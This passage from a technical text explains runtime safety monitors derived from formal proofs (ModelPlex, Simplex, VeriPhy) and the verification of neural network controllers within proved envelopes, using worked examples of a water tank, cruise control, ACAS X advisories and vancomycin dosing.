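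The invariant can also hold when the model is already wrong. If the controller closes the inlet at 9 litres and the level still rises to 9.3, the invariant holds, but the tank is not behaving as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer therefore compare each step of the real system with the steps the model allows.

### The three ModelPlex monitors

The controller monitor checks whether the proof permits the flow f that the controller has just chosen:

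−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

With 1 litre of room and 2 seconds between decisions, the upper limit is 0.5 l/s. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves. If the controller outputs 0.6 l/s, the monitor substitutes a safe command. The controller can be any program, because the monitor checks only its output. Engineers can also use the formula as a specification and prove, before a neural network enters service, that it always satisfies the formula.

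The model monitor compares consecutive readings. If the level was x and the valves have let in f litres per second for t seconds, the model allows a new level x⁺ only if

x⁺ = x + f·t, with x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

The model predicts 9.8 litres after 2 seconds at 0.4 l/s. If the sensor reads 9.95, the check fails. It also fails if 2.1 seconds have passed since the last decision, because the proof assumes that decisions are at most 2 seconds apart.

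The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the tank may already have overflowed. The prediction monitor therefore calculates, before a command takes effect, what could happen until the next decision. It assumes that the real flow differs from the commanded flow by at most δ. In the worst case the level rises by (f + δ)ε, so the command is safe if

x + (f + δ)ε ≤ m, which means f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

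With δ = 0.1 l/s, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.4 l/s. A flow of 0.4 l/s fills the tank to at most 10.0 litres, its capacity. A flow of 0.45 l/s could fill it to 10.1 litres, so the prediction monitor rejects that flow although the controller monitor permits it.

The same bound accounts for the reading of 9.95 litres. A real flow between 0.3 and 0.5 l/s produces a level between 9.6 and 10.0 litres after 2 seconds, and the extra 0.15 litres correspond to a disturbance of 0.075 l/s. A monitor for the exact model would raise an alarm in almost every cycle, because a real sensor rarely reads exactly 9.8. Mitsch and Platzer recommend including the expected disturbance in the model, so that only unexpected deviations trigger the fallback.

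| Monitor | What it checks | When it runs | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whether the proof permits the command | Before the command reaches the valves | Replace the command |
| Prediction | Whether the command keeps the invariant true until the next decision, for every deviation within the bound | Before the command reaches the valves | Replace the command |
| Model | Whether the model allows the change since the last reading | At the start of each cycle | Start the fallback, and revise the model if alarms are frequent |

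Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* also includes a monitor for the proof's initial assumptions, which switches the system off if they are false. An unnecessarily strict assumption can therefore prevent a safe installation from ever starting.

In a simulation by Mitsch and Platzer, a faulty program controlled a 1-litre tank every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the program issued a command for too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced it with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds an unexpected inflow of 0.05 l/s added 0.1 litres. The model monitor detected this inflow at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

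The simulation used no prediction monitor, so nothing guaranteed in advance that the disturbance would be small enough. It still shows why the controller monitor and the model monitor cannot replace each other. The controller monitor would have missed the disturbance, because the command was permissible. The model monitor would have detected the faulty command one cycle later, after the valves had carried it out.

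### Deriving a monitor from a failed proof

Quesel and colleagues used the formulas left over from a failed proof to find a missing restriction on a car. ModelPlex uses such formulas systematically to build monitors. Its theorem prover tries to prove that the model can get from any old state to any new state. This is false in general, so the proof fails, and the conditions that the prover cannot establish become the monitor.

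For the tank, the derivation takes four steps:

1. The prover reduces the repeated control loop to a single cycle.
2. It replaces the model's free choice of flow by the flow that the system actually used, and keeps the condition −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. It solves the equation for the water level, which gives x⁺ = x + f·t.
4. It collects the remaining conditions, such as t ≤ ε.

The result is the model monitor together with the limits on the flow. The prover obtains the controller monitor by skipping the motion of the water and keeping only the conditions on the command. It obtains the prediction monitor by adding the requirement that the invariant stay true under every disturbance within the bound.

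All the difficult reasoning is done before the controller enters service. During operation, the computer only inserts numbers into a formula, and the work grows in proportion to the formula's length. The tank's controller monitor contains 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and the one for a car that adapts to changing speed limits contains 163. Deriving the monitors is not always automatic. For the tank's prediction monitor, Mitsch and Platzer had to do 31 of 135 proof steps by hand.

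If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive states passes the model monitor, then every one of these states is provably safe. This theorem also assumes that the constants do not change. Engineers can add a check for this, for example that nobody has changed ε. The water temperature may change, because it appears in neither the model nor the safety property.

The theorem covers only the moments when the system takes a reading. Between readings, the level could rise above 10 litres and fall again without appearing in the data. To rule this out, Mitsch and Platzer need the bound on the deviation, and therefore need the prediction monitor.

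### Sensor errors and unmeasured quantities

The formulas so far use the true water level, but a real monitor has only a reading of it. Mitsch and Platzer extend the model with a sensor that can be wrong by up to r litres, a flow that can reach d times the commanded value, and a clock that can run slow by a fraction c. The upper limit on the flow becomes

f ≤ (reading's distance from m − r)(1 − c)/(d·ε)

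A reading of 9 litres is 1 litre from m. If r = 0.1 litres, d = 1.1 and c = 1%, the limit is about 0.405 l/s instead of 0.5 l/s.

The form of the disturbance is also an assumption. Multiplying a flow of zero by 1.1 still gives zero, so covering an inlet valve that leaks when closed requires an additive disturbance, and a bound of 0.1 l/s covers leaks up to that rate. Finding out which form fits the installation requires testing both the sensor and the valve.

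When a quantity cannot be measured directly, the model monitor checks whether at least one value within the bounds would explain the readings. The prediction monitor must check every possible value, because even the worst one must not cause an overflow.

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a contradiction across several readings. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 litres and there is no other disturbance. The first reading is 9.00 litres, the controller lets in 0.4 l/s for 2 seconds, and the second reading is 9.95 litres. These two readings fit the model only if the true level is now between 9.85 and 9.90 litres. The controller then drains 0.2 l/s for 2 seconds, and the third reading is 9.70 litres. The last two readings fit the model only if the true level at the second reading was at least 10.00 litres. No true level fits all three readings, even though each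 neighbouring pair fits the model.

A monitor for a partly observed system needs its own proof that the system is safe whenever the checks pass. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain sensors and imprecise actuators, and proves that the resulting monitors, combined with fallback controllers, guarantee safety. Such guarantees depend on correct error bounds and do not cover an attacker who takes over the sensor and reports exactly the values that the model predicts.

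### Switching while the fallback still works

Mitsch and Platzer place their monitors in the Simplex architecture, published in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. An experimental controller operates the system as long as its commands pass the checks. If a command fails, a simpler and highly reliable controller takes over. Safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simpler controller, so the experimental controller can be too complicated to verify.

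The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe. In the ideal model, the tank's inflow can stop at once, so the switch can wait until the tank is full. A train has to switch earlier, while it still has the 215.1 m calculated for the general proof.

The right moment can itself depend on an assumption about others. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, describe a delivery robot that meets an obstacle moving towards it in the same lane. The robot treats a collision as possible when the distance between them falls to

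v·T + w·T + B

Here v is the robot's speed, T is its braking time, w is the assumed maximum speed of an obstacle, and B is an experimentally determined buffer. The robot's behaviour was verified with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. During operation, a monitor compares w with the robot's observations and puts the robot into a safe state if the assumed limit is wrong.

In their example, the robot assumes a speed limit of 0.2 for obstacles, but an obstacle can reach 0.25. If these speeds are in metres per second and braking takes 2 seconds, the obstacle covers 0.5 m while the robot brakes instead of 0.4 m. A monitor on obstacle speed can detect that the limit is wrong only after an obstacle has exceeded it. If the robot observes the higher speed from far away, it can brake earlier. But if the obstacle speeds up only after the robot has started to brake, the alarm comes too late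 to help, and the buffer or another margin has to cover the extra 0.1 m.

Aniculaesei and colleagues treat a false assumption as a violation of the safety property. This is stricter than logically necessary, because a fast obstacle at the other end of a corridor can make an assumption false without endangering anyone. It is still a sensible policy for a robot that can stop without much disruption.

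Their safe state is also limited, because they require only "passive safety", meaning that no collision occurs while the robot is moving. An obstacle may still run into the robot after it has stopped. An aircraft has no comparable option in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying, which relies on more assumptions than braking does.

Aniculaesei and colleagues also describe a Simplex design by Phan and colleagues for robots that can see only part of their surroundings. The design guarantees that the robot avoids collisions if the obstacles stand still. For moving obstacles, its designers expect that they can guarantee passive safety, but only if they know a limit on the obstacles' speed. Safety therefore still depends on assumptions about the surroundings after the robot switches to the simpler controller.

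### Whether a wrong model also defeats the fallback

Engineers usually prove the fallback safe in the same model as the ordinary controller. If the model monitor raises an alarm because that model is wrong, the fallback's safety proof may not apply either.

Mitsch and Platzer require a bound on how far the real system deviates from the model. They use the ideal model for the main safety proof and a second model, which limits the disturbance, for the prediction monitor. As long as the real system stays within that limit, the prediction monitor ensures that the invariant still holds when the fallback takes over. They acknowledge that no controller can guarantee safety if the real system can differ from the model without limit. In that case, their monitors can still detect deviations when readings are taken, but the fallback is only the best available attempt to keep the system safe.

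The fallback must also work under the disturbance. After a flow of 0.4 l/s and the worst disturbance, the tank contains exactly 10 litres. Closing the inlet would be safe in the ideal model, but if 0.1 l/s still leaks in, 0.2 litres overflow before the next decision. At this level, the prediction monitor's formula requires f ≤ −0.1 l/s, so the fallback must drain the tank.

A good fallback tolerates larger deviations than the ordinary controller. Suppose the controller chooses 0.2 l/s at 9 litres and the level reaches 9.7 litres instead of 9.4. The disturbance was 0.15 l/s, which exceeds the 0.1 l/s maximum assumed for the ordinary controller, so the prediction monitor's calculations are no longer reliable. Draining at 1 l/s still lowers the level, because this fallback works as long as the unexpected inflow is below 1 l/s.

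The objection is justified when the fallback depends on the part that has failed. If the outlet is stuck shut and 0.15 l/s leaks in, the tank overflows 2 seconds after reaching 9.7 litres, whatever command the fallback sends. Ariane 5 had a standby inertial unit, but it ran the same software as the active one and failed for the same reason. An overflow pipe would protect the tank better than a second program that operates the same valves. Engineers should therefore list the fallback's assumptions separately and look for those it shares with the ordinary controller.

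The bound on the disturbance has to come from measurements, and it can go out of date, as it did when Lützow and colleagues changed their brake's pressure controller. A prediction monitor that used the old bound would have approved commands without allowing for everything the brake could now do. The tank's formula contains the bound as a symbol, δ, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 l/s requires no new derivation, provided that the fallback can also cope with 0.2 l/s. The permitted flow at 9 litres then falls from 0.4 to 0.3 l/s. Even a computer that updates the bound during operation, like the one on the small robot car, can detect a larger disturbance only by observing it, so a sudden change can exceed the old bound before the update.

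### From formulas to a running program

ModelPlex produces formulas about real numbers, but computers store most real numbers only approximately. If rounding turns 10.001 litres into 10.000, a program can report that a condition holds when it does not. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a chain of tools that turns a verified model into machine code and proves that each step preserves the safety result.

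VeriPhy represents every number by an interval that is certain to contain it. It stores the two ends as 32-bit integers and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. For the tank, the controller monitor has to check 2f + x ≤ 10. Suppose rounding leaves x somewhere between 9.00 and 9.02 litres:

| Requested flow | 2f + x | Result |
|---|---|---|
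| 0.48 l/s | 9.96 to 9.98 | True |
| 0.495 l/s | 9.99 to 10.01 | Unknown |
| 0.51 l/s | 10.02 to 10.04 | False |

The program accepts the command only if the result is true. If the result is false or unknown, it uses the fallback, so rounding can trigger the fallback unnecessarily but cannot make the program accept an unsafe command.

In each cycle, the program that VeriPhy generates gets a command from the untrusted controller and checks it with the controller monitor. If the command passes, the program sends it to the actuators. Otherwise it sends the fallback, which is provably safe as long as the physical assumptions hold. The program then reads the sensors and checks those assumptions with the plant monitor, which corresponds to ModelPlex's model monitor. If this check fails, the program ends the control loop with an error message and leaves recovery to unverified code. Bohrer and colleagues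 state that they cannot guarantee safety in this case.

They also relax the check on the physical system. Their example is a robot that drives along a corridor and can stop almost instantly. If it is d metres from an obstacle and moves at speed v, the exact model predicts a distance of d − v·t after t seconds. The plant monitor requires only that the new distance be at least v(ε − t), which is enough room to continue at the same speed until the next decision is due.

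With d = 1 m, v = 0.2 m/s, ε = 1 s and a reading after 0.5 s, the exact model predicts 0.90 m, while the relaxed check accepts any reading of at least 0.10 m. A slightly inaccurate reading of 0.88 m no longer causes an alarm, but neither does a reading of 0.15 m, which would mean that the robot had covered 0.85 m instead of 0.10 m. If the robot is that fast, it may hit the obstacle before it can react to the next reading. The relaxed check therefore avoids false alarms but also ignores some clear evidence that the model is wrong. An installation could add a narrower check that warns the operator without stopping the robot.

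VeriPhy translates the program into machine code with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Because several theorem provers contribute to the result, Bohrer and colleagues also export the safety proof from KeYmaera X, the successor of KeYmaera, and check it with a separate verified program. This check protects against a bug in KeYmaera X, just as a second checker protects against a bug in ProB. The proofs have around 200,000 steps, and checking the one for the corridor robot takes 6.5 seconds.

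The timing assumption can also fail, because a program that pauses for garbage collection can miss the deadline ε. The generated program collects garbage in every cycle, which keeps the delays short and predictable.

*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* reports tests of the code on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and in the AirSim simulator. The team's later work uses a different logical foundation, based on games between the controller and its environment, to make execution more robust and support more kinds of model.

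The guarantee still assumes that six user-supplied external functions work as specified, including those that read the sensors and command the actuators. It also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory. The published version treats every sensor reading as exact, so its intervals account for rounding errors but not measurement errors. The method could in principle represent measurement errors too.

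Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in interface code of this kind. A driver that reports distances in the wrong unit would give wrong numbers to every monitor, and the verified program would process them as specified. These few functions therefore have to be tested on each installation with its own sensors and actuators, for example by placing an obstacle at a known distance and comparing that distance with the value that reaches the monitor.

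## Proving a learned controller safe within an operating envelope

Before deploying a neural network, engineers can prove that it never chooses an action that ModelPlex's controller monitor would reject. The proof holds only within an operating envelope, the set of states and surroundings it covers.

A neural network calculates its output from its inputs using many numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the network performs well on examples or in simulation. The networks discussed here consist mainly of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. No engineer writes down the rule the network follows, so there is no design to prove correct step by step.

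A controller can perform well in simulation and still be unsafe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. The airship completed a simulated test of 30,000 time steps without crashing. They then verified the network and found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation drew gusts at random, and the sequences that would have caused a crash were extremely rare.

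### Three verification tasks

Suppose a network controls the acceleration of a car that follows another car.

Input-output verification examines the network alone. It can show, for example, that the network brakes whenever the gap is below 10 m and the car is closing in at more than 5 m/s. This does not prove that the car avoids a collision, because the analysis leaves out how far the car travels while braking.

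Closed-loop verification combines the network with the equations of motion. A tool starts from a set of possible states and calculates which states the car can reach after one control cycle, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car is safe for the period analysed. The tool has to approximate each set by a slightly larger one and calculates the next set from it, so the errors accumulate. If each step made the sets 5% wider than they should be, after 50 steps they would be more than eleven times their true width and would probably include collisions that cannot happen. Teuber and colleagues note that such guarantees typically cover seconds, whereas a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is.

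Engineers can get a guarantee for unlimited time by starting from a control envelope they have already proved safe, like the one for the train. The envelope's proof covers the motion, so they only have to show that the network always chooses a permitted action, which they can do with input-output verification.

The method depends on having such an envelope. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns a drone that can stay airborne for an arbitrary time and whose motion is too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools. Of the available tools, CORA could analyse the motion only for a limited time, and Marabou could analyse the network but not differential equations. The drone's developers therefore replaced their goal with two weaker ones, one that left out the overall motion and another that had a time limit.

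### A query that must have no solution

Teuber and colleagues call their method for linking a network to a proved envelope VerSAILLE. They explain it with a cruise control that must not hit the car ahead, which drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, c the closing speed (the car's own speed minus that of the car ahead), b the braking deceleration and T the longest time between two decisions. The invariant is

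p > 0 and c² ≤ 2b·p

This is the train's invariant, with the gap replacing the distance to the stopping point and the closing speed replacing the train's speed.

The envelope always permits full braking. It permits another acceleration a only if the car can still brake in time at the next decision:

(c + aT)² < 2b(p − cT − aT²/2)

A further condition covers cases in which the gap is smallest between two decisions. The network receives p and c and outputs a. VerSAILLE then asks a verifier to find a state that satisfies

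invariant(state) ∧ ¬permitted(state, network(state))

The sign ¬ means "not". A solution is a state from which the car can still avoid a collision, but in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope. Suppose b = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s and c = 10 m/s, so the car needs 10 m to brake to the speed of the car ahead. At a gap of 12 m the invariant holds, but if the network keeps the speed constant, only 7 m remain at the next decision, so this state is a solution. At a gap of 16 m, the same action leaves 11 m and is permitted.

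If the query has no solution, the envelope's proof carries over to the network:

1. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. Since the query has no solution, the network chooses a permitted action in this state.
3. According to the envelope's proof, every permitted action keeps the invariant true until the next decision.
4. The same reasoning applies at the next decision, and at every later one.

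A single solution to the query breaks this chain, because the invariant may be false after the forbidden action. The query excludes states outside the invariant because the car never reaches them, so the network may do anything there. If the query included these states, it could reject a safe network.

To make the argument rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in KeYmaera X's logic that produces exactly the same outputs. They prove that if the query has no solution, this program satisfies the same safety formula as the envelope. However, a solution does not prove that the car will crash, because the network may never steer it into that state.

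### Searching the whole input space

The invariant contains c², so its boundary is a curve, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, divide the input space into regions and pass each region to an existing verifier. This approximation can make a safe decision look unsafe, so an exact solver checks every suspected counterexample. The exact check is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each small enough region, so the solver can use one linear formula there instead of the whole network.

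Dividing the query efficiently matters as much as solving it. Simply expanding the query for one aircraft network could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations of conditions, but the method needed only about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues trained a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLU units. Their tool took 87 seconds to show that the network was unsafe and list every region with a forbidden action. About 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions, and the simulated car crashed when started from some of them.

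Three of the four closed-loop tools tested on 0.009% of the states reached no verdict. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for one control cycle of 0.1 seconds. VerSAILLE's tool took 124 seconds to verify a retrained version of the network on the full range of states for unlimited time. The comparison favours VerSAILLE because it starts from an existing proof about the car's motion, while the other tools have to analyse the motion themselves.

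NNV might still have given a guarantee with no time limit by showing that no run leaves the invariant. But it cannot represent the invariant's curved boundary, so Teuber and colleagues had to leave out states close to it, where the network was most likely to make a mistake. With one choice of settings, NNV then accepted even the unsafe network for gaps between 2 and 3.

The experiment used gaps up to 100, relative speeds up to 200 and a braking deceleration of 100. If the units are metres and seconds, that deceleration is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. The results therefore demonstrate the method but do not apply to a real car.

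### The car ahead brakes

The network's safety proof also relies on the envelope's assumption that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The query contains only the gap and the closing speed, so no analysis of the network can reveal that the assumption is false.

Suppose the car drives at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a car moving at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². If the car ahead does not brake, as the proof assumes, the following car closes only 10 m of the gap while slowing to 20 m/s, so 30 m is enough. But if both cars brake fully at the same moment, the gap keeps closing at 10 m/s and they collide after 3 seconds, with the following car at 15 m/s and the car ahead at 5 m/s. The following car needs 90 m to stop and the car ahead needs 40 m, so a safe gap would have been more than 50 m. The proof does not cover a road where the car ahead may brake, even if the network chose only permitted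 actions.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, remove the assumption. In their model of a single motorway lane, the other car may brake or accelerate at any time within fixed limits. If the controlled car is behind, its invariant requires

x + v²/(2b) + L < x₀ + v₀²/(2B)

Here x and v are the following car's position and speed, x₀ and v₀ are those of the car ahead, L is the length of a car, b is the deceleration that the following car can always achieve, and B is the greatest deceleration of the car ahead. The following car must be able to stop more than a car length short of where the car ahead would stop.

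This replaces the assumption of constant speed with a limit, B, on how hard other cars can brake, which is far more realistic. Someone still has to establish B for the cars that use the road. If the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, it stops in 25 m and the safe gap in the example grows to more than 65 m.

The network in this study also receives the states of up to three cars further ahead. Prebet and colleagues assume that each of these cars is faster than the one behind it. They also assume that the surrounding software converts the network's output ("brake", "idle" or "accelerate") into the right acceleration.

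The simulator supplied for the study violated the last assumption. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the new target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network in an environment where the actions set the acceleration directly.

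The new network was also unsafe. Prebet and colleagues report 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment and 3,593 in a setting labelled "braking". These numbers count examples of unsafe behaviour that the analysis found, so they do not measure how often the car would crash in traffic.

VerSAILLE can add another assumption by limiting the proof to the range of inputs on which developers trained the network, discarding every run of the model that leaves this range. If the network lets the gap grow beyond 100 m and the car then closes in again, the proof no longer covers the car, even though the network caused the departure. The model of a car that must not exceed a set speed had the same weakness, because the modeled motion ended at that speed.

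### Advice to pilots

Teuber and colleagues also applied VerSAILLE to networks for ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Earlier researchers had proposed the networks as a compact way to encode the system's vertical advice, and Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope for ACAS X. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The previous advisory determines which network applies.

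The safety property is that the aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, defined by limits of 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. The analysis covered these inputs:

- a height difference of up to 8,000 feet (about 2,400 m)
- a vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft of up to 100 feet per second (30 m/s), up or down
- between 6 and 40 seconds until the possible collision
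- an intruder in level flight

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
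| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been climbing as advised when the network reverses its advice and calls for a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later the aircraft have a near mid-air collision that different advice would have avoided.

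In each counterexample region, the network is a single linear function and gives forbidden advice for at least one input. The number of regions depends on how finely the network divides the input space, so 49,428 regions are not necessarily more dangerous than 5,259.

The two safe results depend on the intruder flying level. Teuber and colleagues searched part of the input space for climbing and descending intruders and found counterexamples for both networks. In one, the network followed a "do not climb" advisory with an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which led to a near mid-air collision. In these counterexamples, the advised vertical speed is relative to the intruder's. Relative and absolute vertical speeds are the same when the intruder flies level.

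Following Jeannin and colleagues, the analysis also excludes the advisory "clear of conflict". A network that always reported "clear of conflict" would therefore pass, just as a safety proof with contradictory assumptions succeeds trivially. Engineers need separate evidence that the network warns pilots when necessary. The envelope also assumes that pilots follow the advice with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or a third for strengthened advisories.

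These networks, with 270 units, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. Other methods can verify networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but only over tiny parts of the input space, such as slightly altered versions of one image. A proof that a controller is safe for unlimited time has to cover every state in the invariant.

### Errors in the network's inputs

VerSAILLE's query gives the network the true state, but a real network receives measurements. The car in the earlier example has b = 5 m/s², makes a decision every half second and has a closing speed of 10 m/s. At a measured gap of 16 m, the network may keep its speed. If the true gap is 14 m, only 9 m remain at the next decision. The car needs 10 m to brake, so it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 3 m/s.

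In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) account for errors in state estimation with a closed-loop analysis that treats the controller, its sensors and the state-estimation software as one system. They calculate the starting states from which the worst possible sequence of errors and disturbances would lead to failure. They applied the method to an aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to follow the centre line while taxiing, and to a rover with a neural network.

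For a neural network, a verifier first determines the range of commands the network could give for any estimate within the error bound. The analysis then assumes the worst command in this range at every moment. It may reject a safe controller, but it cannot accept an unsafe one as long as the error stays within the bound. The guarantee has a time limit, unlike VerSAILLE's.

Lin and colleagues point out that users can always choose an error bound large enough to cover every error in operation, though a larger bound makes the result more conservative. Users have to find out how large the bound must be for each installation. For example, a bound measured with one camera in daylight may be too small at night.

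Engineers could extend VerSAILLE's query similarly. For every true state in the invariant and every measurement of it within the error bound, the action the network chooses from the measurement would have to be permitted in the true state.

### One envelope, many installations

The envelope's proof can leave parameters as symbols, but the check of the network generally uses numbers. A medical example shows how the two fit together. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. They require that every dose satisfy

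current concentration + highest rise caused by the dose ≤ safe limit

If the limit is 20 units and the patient already has 12, the dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Sirman and colleagues used the theorem prover Rocq to show that this condition keeps the concentration within the limit for any number of doses. The proof assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak, so the effect of earlier doses is no longer rising when a new one is given.

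In Rocq, the patient's absorption rate, elimination rate and blood volume are symbols, so the proof covers every patient whose body behaves as the model describes. Marabou checks the network with particular numbers for these constants, so a patient with different constants needs a new check.

The same applies to a car with weaker brakes. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 16 m, holding that speed for half a second leaves 11 m. This is enough for a car with b = 5 m/s², which needs 10 m to brake, but a car with b = 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m. The envelope's proof covers both cars, but a network that passes the query for the first can fail it for the second. If the proof needs only a minimum deceleration, as the train's does, an operator can check the network once for the weakest brakes in the fleet and accept longer gaps for the other cars.

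Rocq accepts Marabou's verdict as an axiom without checking it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the result. In one case, the translation produced strict inequalities, which Marabou cannot handle. Treating "less than" as "less than or equal" would have been unsound, so Sirman and colleagues reformulated the property.

Their model treats the body as a single compartment, and they did not evaluate how well the network treats infections. A network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the safety property, so, as with the aircraft, a safety proof has to be combined with evidence that the controller performs its task.

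### Retraining and repair

Retraining can change every weight, so a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one, even if the two behave almost identically in tests. The envelope's proof does not depend on the weights and remains valid, so engineers only need to rerun the query on the new network.

Teuber and colleagues continued training their unsafe cruise-control network, starting about 13% of the runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network chose forbidden actions only at gaps of at most 0.08 and low relative speeds. An emergency braking controller can take over in this small region, and the new check confirmed that the network was safe everywhere else in the range.

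Retraining does not always succeed. Prebet and colleagues tested an improved version of their motorway network, and it still failed, with 4,852 crashes in the default environment and 8,713 in the "braking" setting.

Checking each aircraft network took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours, which is acceptable if developers retrain only occasionally. A network that keeps learning in operation would need a new check before each update takes effect, and at five and a half hours per check it could update only about four times a day.

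*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to correct a controller without retraining it, because retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. Blocking the last action before a collision is not enough, because the decisive mistake may have happened many steps earlier, when the car was already going too fast to stop.

Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each cell:

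1. The program calculates the reachable states step by step until it finds a possible safety violation.
2. It searches for other actions that would avoid the violation.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches again, now for a safe sequence that is one step longer.
4. It combines the changes for all violations, resolves conflicts between them and changes the actions in the affected cells.
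5. It repeats the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The last step is necessary even though the controller stays the same in all other cells, because after a change the car can reach states it never reached before, where an old action may be unsafe.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. The guarantee normally has a time limit, but it becomes unlimited if every state reachable in the next step is already in the current set, because further steps then add no new states. ReachECO repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks, including cruise control. However, it can end without a result, and it does not apply directly to ordinary ReLU networks, which have no such cells. Kresse and colleagues used a type of network that developers can train in the usual way and then convert exactly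 into a digital circuit.

Which parts of the proof engineers have to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | Envelope's proof | Check of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Still valid | Repeat |
| Weaker brakes | Still valid if the new value meets the proof's conditions | Repeat with the new value |
| Larger sensor errors | Valid only if it allows for the new error bound | Repeat for all measurements within the new bound |
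| The car ahead may brake | Needs a new proof | Repeat with the new invariant and permitted actions |

Retraining alone does not extend the guarantee to new surroundings. If developers trained the cruise-control network on situations where the car ahead brakes, it might learn to keep a longer gap. But the network could still pass the original query with a gap that is safe only if the car ahead keeps its speed.

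## Detecting that a learned controller has left its envelope

If a proof covers gaps of up to 100 m, a program can compare each measured gap with that limit. That comparison doesn't show whether the car ahead is about to brake, whether the road is icy, or whether the network has estimated the gap wrongly from the camera image.

### Why a range check is not enough

A range check needs a measurement, and many of the facts in a safety proof have none. Friction, for instance, becomes apparent only when a car brakes or its wheels slip. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) give the example of an autonomous car that has to estimate other drivers' intentions in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They want designers to find the weakest assumptions that still guarantee safety, because these exclude the fewest situations, but the car must also be able to check them efficiently while it drives.

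An assumption that can be checked during operation may be stricter than the one the proof needs. Suppose a car's safety proof needs distance estimates within 1 m of the truth. The car cannot check this without knowing the true distance. Its designers might instead assume daylight and a clean lens, after tests have shown that the estimates are accurate enough in those conditions. They then give up the guarantee on many nights when the estimates would have been good enough.

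Looking for unusual inputs does not solve the problem either. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor and apply them to a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The examples in this table are illustrations:

| What the monitor looks for | Example | What it can miss |
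|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the design range | Visibility is below the specified minimum | Errors in permitted conditions |
| Images unlike the training images ("out of distribution") | The runway has markings that no training image contains | Errors on ordinary-looking images |
| Signs that the network is failing | The detected runway disappears for one frame | Errors that leave no trace in the network's outputs or internal values |

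Some detectors of unusual images measure how far an image is from the nearest training images. Others use a second network to compress and rebuild each image, and flag the images it rebuilds badly. Neither method measures the error of the network that finds the runway. Dario and colleagues cite a finding by Guerin and colleagues that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

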